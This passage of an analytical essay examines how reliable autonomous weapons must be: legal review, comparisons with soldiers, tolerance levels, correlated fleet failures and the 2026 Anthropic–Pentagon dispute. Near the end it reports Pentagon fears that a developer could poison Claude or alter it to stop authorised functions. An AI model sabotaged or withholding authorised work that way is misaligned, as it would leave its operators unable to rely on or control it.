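The treaty does not specify how much a weapon must change before it counts as new, so it is unclear whether retraining requires another review. Reviewing every retrained network would be slow, but without any further review, the munition's choice of targets could change after lawyers had approved it. States could, for example, require a new review whenever an update increases errors on any protected type of vehicle. They do not have to publish their reviews, so other governments usually cannot check whether a state has followed this rule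 or any other.

International rules on testing are still weak. In 2019 the members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed non-binding guiding principles that make risk assessment part of designing, testing and deploying new weapons technology. Just Security reports that the United Nations called in 2023 for a binding treaty by 2026, and that governments still disagree about which weapons it would cover. The convention's members are due to discuss the subject again at a review conference in November 2026. Even if they made the principle on risk assessment binding, it would not require states to run a particular number of trials or share the results.

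## How reliable is reliable enough, and who bears the risk of early failures

Testers can estimate how often a weapon attacks the wrong target, but somebody has to decide what rate is acceptable. Governments have largely left this open, and philosophers disagree. Some would compare the weapon with an average soldier, while others ask whether it makes the civilians around it safer. Any answer must also cover the weapon's first years in service, when its faults are least known.

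### The average soldier

Lin and colleagues propose accepting a robot whose mistakes are no worse on average than a typical soldier's. They think perfect target identification may be too much to demand of a machine when soldiers can't achieve it, and they suspect that human conduct in war is "a low hurdle to clear". Their standard is appealing because if a robot would attack fewer of the wrong people than the soldiers it replaced, refusing to use it would lead to avoidable deaths.

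But Lin and colleagues give no error rate for soldiers, and there does not seem to be a reliable public figure. Without one, nobody can apply the standard. A robot that attacks the wrong target in 1% of engagements would make this mistake twice as often as soldiers if their rate is 0.5%, but only a fifth as often if their rate is 5%.

One of the few published comparisons between software and humans concerns Maven, which the Pentagon uses to find targets. According to the defence website War on the Rocks, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time in evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, against 84% for human analysts, so it would have failed a test that required it to match humans at that task. However, the figures date from 2024, and identifying an object is only part of deciding to fire at it. Analysts at a desk also work under less strain than soldiers under attack.

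An army could put its soldiers and the robot through the same exercises with harmless weapons. Soldiers who know nobody can hurt them will probably make fewer mistakes than in battle, so their error rate would be too strict a standard for the robot. However, the robot's own results could be too favourable if the mock enemy were less inventive than a real one.

The word "typical" is also a problem, because the typical soldier's error rate can differ from the average. Suppose 100 soldiers have 20 encounters each. Ninety-five make no mistakes, and the other five wrongly fire four times each. The average error rate is 1%, but the typical soldier's is zero. A robot with a 1% error rate would match the average but do worse than 95 of the 100 soldiers.

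The standard also depends on which humans the weapon is compared with. In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Erich Riesen argues that autonomous weapons should obey the laws of war as well as the average system that keeps a human in control, such as a piloted drone. If infantry err in 3% of engagements, drone crews in 1% and a robot in 2%, the robot is better than the infantry but fails Riesen's test. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, a paper on the ethics of developing such weapons, recommends comparing each weapon with whatever else could do the same job. This seems the fairest test because it compares the weapon with what the army would otherwise have used.

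Error rates per engagement also don't account for the number of engagements. As with guided drones, an army could make more wrongful attacks in total if it used robots to attack many more targets. War on the Rocks reports that in the 2026 war with Iran, American commanders used Maven with Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The pace was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

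### A bridge and a malaria drug

A different standard came from a debate about responsibility. In 2007 the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow (not the Sparrow who wrote about testing for the Institute for Defense Analyses) imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argued that nobody could fairly be tried for this, because the designers could not predict what the machine would learn to do, the commander did not choose the target, and a machine cannot be punished. He held that someone must be responsible for killings in war, so he concluded that armies must not use such weapons.

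In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) reply that a commander who arms a child is responsible for what the child does, even if the child is almost competent to fight. People who send out an almost autonomous robot are likewise responsible for what it does. But Simpson and Müller think some of a robot's wrongful killings might still be nobody's fault, and they explain why with the example of a bridge.

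A bridge's specification might require it to carry vehicles of up to 5 tons for 100 years, at temperatures from −20 to 50 degrees Celsius. Whoever sets these limits has to weigh the cost of a stronger bridge against the harm a collapse would do, and consider who would be harmed. The result is the tolerance level, the degree of reliability the bridge must have.

If a bridge collapses because a driver took a 7-ton lorry across it, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the engineer allowed too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector as well. But if it collapses in a flood expected only once in 300 years, no one is responsible for the deaths if building for such a flood would have wasted resources.

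With some products, a single failure doesn't show whether the product meets its tolerance level. Simpson and Müller use the example of the malaria drug mefloquine, and suppose that it is allowed to cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in 1,000. If one patient hallucinates, doctors can't tell whether the drug is within the limit unless they know how many people took it and how many of them hallucinated. The same is true of an autonomous weapon, since a single attack on a bus is consistent with an error rate of 1% or of 0.001%.

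The drug example also shows that a maker can be responsible for harm without being to blame for it. The maker sells the drug knowing it will harm a few people, so it is responsible for that harm and may owe them compensation. But if the drug is as reliable as morality requires and does more good than harm, the maker is not to blame, because it has done everything it ought to have done.

Simpson and Müller argue that public authorities should set the tolerance level, engineers should build robots that meet it, and commanders should use them only in the conditions it covers. Anyone who fails in their duty is to blame for the wrongful killings that result. If everyone does their duty, the robot might still attack, say, one civilian for every 100 combatants. Such a killing would be tragic and would infringe the victim's rights, but no one would be to blame for it.

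This scheme needs figures that armed forces rarely have. Suppose the limit is one wrongful attack in 100, and investigators find three in 200 attacks. A weapon exactly at the limit would produce three or more about a third of the time, so the maker could plausibly blame bad luck. If investigators miss most wrongful attacks, almost any maker could make the same claim.

### Whose risk falls and whose rises

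One could object that autonomous weapons are acceptable only if they never kill civilians. Civilians in the country under attack have not agreed to face them and seem to gain nothing from them. The attacking country makes its own soldiers safer and leaves foreign civilians to bear the risk of malfunctions.

Simpson and Müller answer with a set of imaginary policies for a population of 20 million. The first two policies come from the philosopher James Lenman.

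| Policy | Each person's risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F causes fewer deaths than E, but it exposes a million people to five times their original risk for the benefit of others. Lenman's "Precaution Thesis" rules this out because it requires anyone who imposes a risk to take reasonable precautions for each person affected and to be able to justify the risk to each of them. Policy G meets this requirement because everyone's risk falls, even though some people gain more. Policy H would be fairer, but no army can achieve its equivalent with robots, because robots take soldiers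 off the battlefield while civilians remain there.

Using robots can therefore be fair if it resembles G. Let *r*₁ be the civilians' risk of an unjust death when only humans fight, and *r*₂ their risk when the force includes robots. Simpson and Müller set two conditions:

1. *r*₂ must be lower than *r*₁.
2. *r*₂ must be as low as is technologically feasible.

Autonomous weapons have been compared to a dam above a valley that often floods. The dam creates a new danger because it might burst, but the villagers are better off if it drowns fewer people than the floods did. An army must not use autonomous weapons that increase the risk to enemy civilians merely to protect its own soldiers.

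This is a better standard than the comparison with an average soldier because it concerns the risk people face, which depends on the number of attacks as well as the error rate. It also protects minorities if armies apply it to each group separately. Suppose a district has 8,000 townspeople and 2,000 farmers, and soldiers would wrongly kill 0.2% of each group, or 20 people in total. Robots would kill only 0.05% of the townspeople, but they confuse tractors with military vehicles and would kill 0.5% of the farmers. Total deaths would fall from 20 to 14, but deaths among farmers would rise from 4 to 10. Simpson and Müller use a single risk figure for all civilians, but under the Precaution Thesis the farmers have a strong complaint.

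The second condition is harder to apply. Another year of work may always produce a better classifier, and it is unclear how much an army must spend to have done what is feasible. The bridge's designers could take cost into account, so presumably a robot's designers can too, but the two conditions include no method for doing so.

Simpson and Müller leave open whether *r*₂ will generally be lower than *r*₁. They think robots could meet their conditions most easily in air-to-air combat, underwater, in space and on nearly uninhabited land. They expected that within a decade robots might tell armoured vehicles from unarmoured ones in eastern Ukraine, or recognise pick-up trucks with mounted guns in Syria. The second task looks much harder, because a farmer's pick-up with a pump on the back could resemble an armed one.

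Simpson and Müller conclude that governments must regulate the design and manufacture of these weapons, because the civilians at risk cannot consent to them or inspect them. They argue that authorities should set the tolerance level and license each type of robot only after thorough testing. By this standard American policy is incomplete, since Directive 3000.09 sets no maximum failure rate. Their position is "Regulate; don't ban", though they accept that other objections, such as robots making war more likely, could still count against using them.

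### Safe at sea, unsafe in a town

In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, Wood (2024) doubts that reliability is a property of a weapon alone. A rifle jams more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest, and less often if a trained marine keeps it clean. He therefore asks whether a weapon is reliable for a particular task when a particular user employs it. For an autonomous weapon, the user includes the technicians who maintain, arm and transport it. He argues that the fair comparison is between people with autonomous weapons and people with ordinary ones.

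Suppose a munition attacks military boats and vehicles but mistakes 5% of the civilian ones it examines for military ones, with independent errors. Over the open sea it meets one civilian boat on one mission in 50, so it makes a wrongful attack on 0.1% of missions. In a town it might examine 30 civilian vehicles before it finds a military one, and the chance of a wrongful attack is then about 79%. If the commander checked for civilian boats before each launch at sea and found nine in ten of them, the rate there would fall to 0.01%.

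The example supports Wood's view. An army that banned the munition because of its record in towns would lose a weapon that works well at sea, and one that approved it everywhere because of its record at sea would kill many civilians. Licensing the munition task by task would fit this view, but each licence should specify the training users need and lapse when conditions change, for example when refugees begin to cross that stretch of sea in small boats.

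Wood's account of who is at fault needs more care. He discusses missiles that home in on the strongest radio source nearby and generally can't tell a military transmitter from a civilian one. If a commander fires one where there are civilian transmitters, it may "predictably misbehave", and Wood blames the commander for negligence. That is reasonable for these missiles because their limits are known, but a commander can't allow for a limit that nobody has found. If a manufacturer had tested a munition only at sea and described it as suitable everywhere, the manufacturer and the officials who approved it would bear much of the blame for any harm it did in a town.

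A manufacturer could also misuse the idea by blaming every failure on the user, so that no evidence could show its weapon to be unreliable. To prevent this, the manufacturer would have to state the weapon's limits before the army used it.

Wood adds that people can rely on something, such as a combat dog, without understanding how it works. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a handler has time to learn a dog's habits, and a software update can quickly introduce the same fault into thousands of weapons.

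### A thousand robots with the same fault

When many robots are copies of the same system, their average error rate does not fully measure the danger. Suppose an army sends out 1,000 robots in a day, and each has a 1% chance of making one wrongful attack. The expected number of wrongful attacks is 10. If the robots err independently, the actual number will usually be close to 10, with a standard deviation of about 3, and the chance of more than 30 is below one in a million.

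If instead all the robots share a fault that some condition triggers on 1% of days, there will be no wrongful attacks on 99 days in 100 and 1,000 on the other. The average is still 10. For *n* robots with error probability *p*, the standard deviation is

√(np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ))

where ρ is the correlation between any two robots' errors. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. With 1,000 robots, a correlation of only 0.1 raises the standard deviation from about 3 to about 32, and a correlation of 1 raises it to nearly 100.

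A comparison with the average soldier would treat all these forces as equal. The condition that *r*₂ be lower than *r*₁ would too, because each civilian's risk is the same whether the errors come singly or together. This may be acceptable to someone who counts only expected deaths, but a thousand wrongful attacks in a day could destroy a town or widen a war, and they might be over before anyone could stop the robots. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* cites a warning that small tactical mistakes could become catastrophic before people have time to intervene.

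Soldiers can also make the same mistake together, for instance after a false report or a bad order. But they differ in what they see and how they react, and some may refuse to fire. Identical robots given similar sensor readings vary much less.

Regulators could therefore set a second limit, on the chance of a very large failure. If they required the chance of more than 30 wrongful attacks in a day to be below one in a million, the 1,000 robots that err independently would pass and those with the shared fault would fail. An army could also buy two types of robot with unrelated faults and use 500 of each. The chance that all 1,000 erred on the same day would fall from 1% to 0.01%, but the chance that at least 500 did would rise to about 2%. A simpler way to limit the damage would be to send out ten robots first and check the results, but this would work only if the condition that triggers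 the fault had appeared by then.

### Whether combat may serve as a test

Some faults will probably appear only in war, as the first-generation problem suggests, so an army's first use of a robot is partly an experiment. Unlike patients in a medical trial, who have agreed to take part and may benefit from the treatment, civilians near a battle have not agreed to anything, and the people who benefit from what engineers learn may live in another country or fight in a later war.

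Lin and colleagues point out that the laws of war give civilians no right to know the risks they face from weapons, and only require armies to try to minimise harm to them. They conclude that the morality of using robots does not depend on informed consent. Their account of the law may be correct, but it does not make the distribution of risk fair.

Suppose an army fights 1,000 engagements a year. Soldiers would make 10 wrongful attacks a year, while robots would make 20 in their first year and, after repairs, 5 a year for the next four. Over five years, the robots would make 40 wrongful attacks and the soldiers 50, but people who live near the fighting in the first year would face twice the risk from robots that they would have faced from soldiers. Like policy F, using the robots would raise some people's risk to reduce other people's. It would also violate Simpson and Müller's first condition,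 which requires robots to be safer than soldiers when the army first uses them.

The usual reply is that delay also leads to deaths. If the robots would make only 5 wrongful attacks from the start, every extra year of trials would allow 5 more than necessary. The army's own soldiers also suffer during the delay. Riesen argues that states should spare their soldiers unnecessary psychological and moral harm as well as death, and that a ban would give up large moral gains. These harms are real, but the argument assumes that the robots are better, which the trials are meant to establish.

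Gradual release, which *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* also supports, exposes fewer people to the risk. In the five-year example, an army that used robots in only 100 of the first year's 1,000 engagements would cause one extra wrongful attack instead of ten. However, its engineers would have about 2 failures to learn from instead of 20, so the dangerous period might last longer. The people near those 100 engagements would still face double the risk.

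It would be fairer to begin where the robot is already likely to be safer than soldiers, such as on the open sea. An army could also promise to investigate early attacks and compensate the victims, much as Simpson and Müller think a drug maker might have to.

The objection is weaker when the people at risk also stand to gain, though anyone killed by an early failure gains nothing. In Ukraine, where developers update drones within weeks, civilians near the front may benefit from better weapons later in the same war. Civilians who face a foreign army's first robots have less to gain.

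### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed publicly about whether AI was ready for fully autonomous weapons. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) explains why Anthropic, which Amodei heads, would not allow this use of Claude. He wrote that the most advanced AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" and would put American troops and civilians at risk. Without proper oversight, they also could not be relied on to exercise the judgment of trained troops. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and said the Pentagon had not accepted an offer to work together to make the systems more reliable. Fortune (2026) reported in February that he attributed the problem to a "basic unpredictability" in current models.

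Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, says in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* that the military is developing procedures that allow different levels of autonomy depending on the risk. One of his examples is a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves 90 seconds to respond. He says a person might be unable to identify it by eye, and he considers an autonomous response low-risk because it would happen in space. Another example is a laser that shoots down drones over a base where soldiers are asleep.

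Michael also wanted a "reliable, steady partner", meaning a company that would not withdraw its help halfway through. Fortune (2026) reported in March that he worried a rogue developer could "poison the model" and make it ineffective. In September, a federal appeals court considered a similar concern and let the Pentagon keep treating Anthropic as a supply chain risk. *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that the majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" the company might alter Claude to stop it performing authorised functions. Anthropic disagreed with the ruling. The case concerned whether the Pentagon could depend on Anthropic as a supplier, and did not settle how often Claude would choose the wrong target.

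The two sides were closer on the weapons themselves than they appeared. Michael's examples involve few or no civilians, and armed forces have used automatic weapons longest in missile defence. Amodei was talking about advanced AI in general. They could both be right if Claude is too unreliable to choose targets in a town but reliable enough to help intercept a missile in space. Neither man's statement gave an error rate for Claude or the rate a weapon would need to achieve.

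Their disagreement about permission was harder to resolve. Michael says Anthropic offered exceptions for the missile and for a drone swarm, but that he could not predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. The Pentagon therefore insisted on permission for all lawful uses. Anthropic disputes parts of his account. Nobody can test a model for a use they haven't foreseen, so test results could not justify such a broad permission in advance. But a contract can permit a use without declaring the model fit for it, and the Pentagon could still test each use before relying on it.

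War on the Rocks argues that no office in the Pentagon can independently evaluate this kind of AI on the scale required, although it also sees problems in leaving such decisions to private companies. The laser would be a sensible place to start testing. Testers could fly drones, friendly aircraft and birds past a disarmed version and compare its mistakes with those of a human crew.
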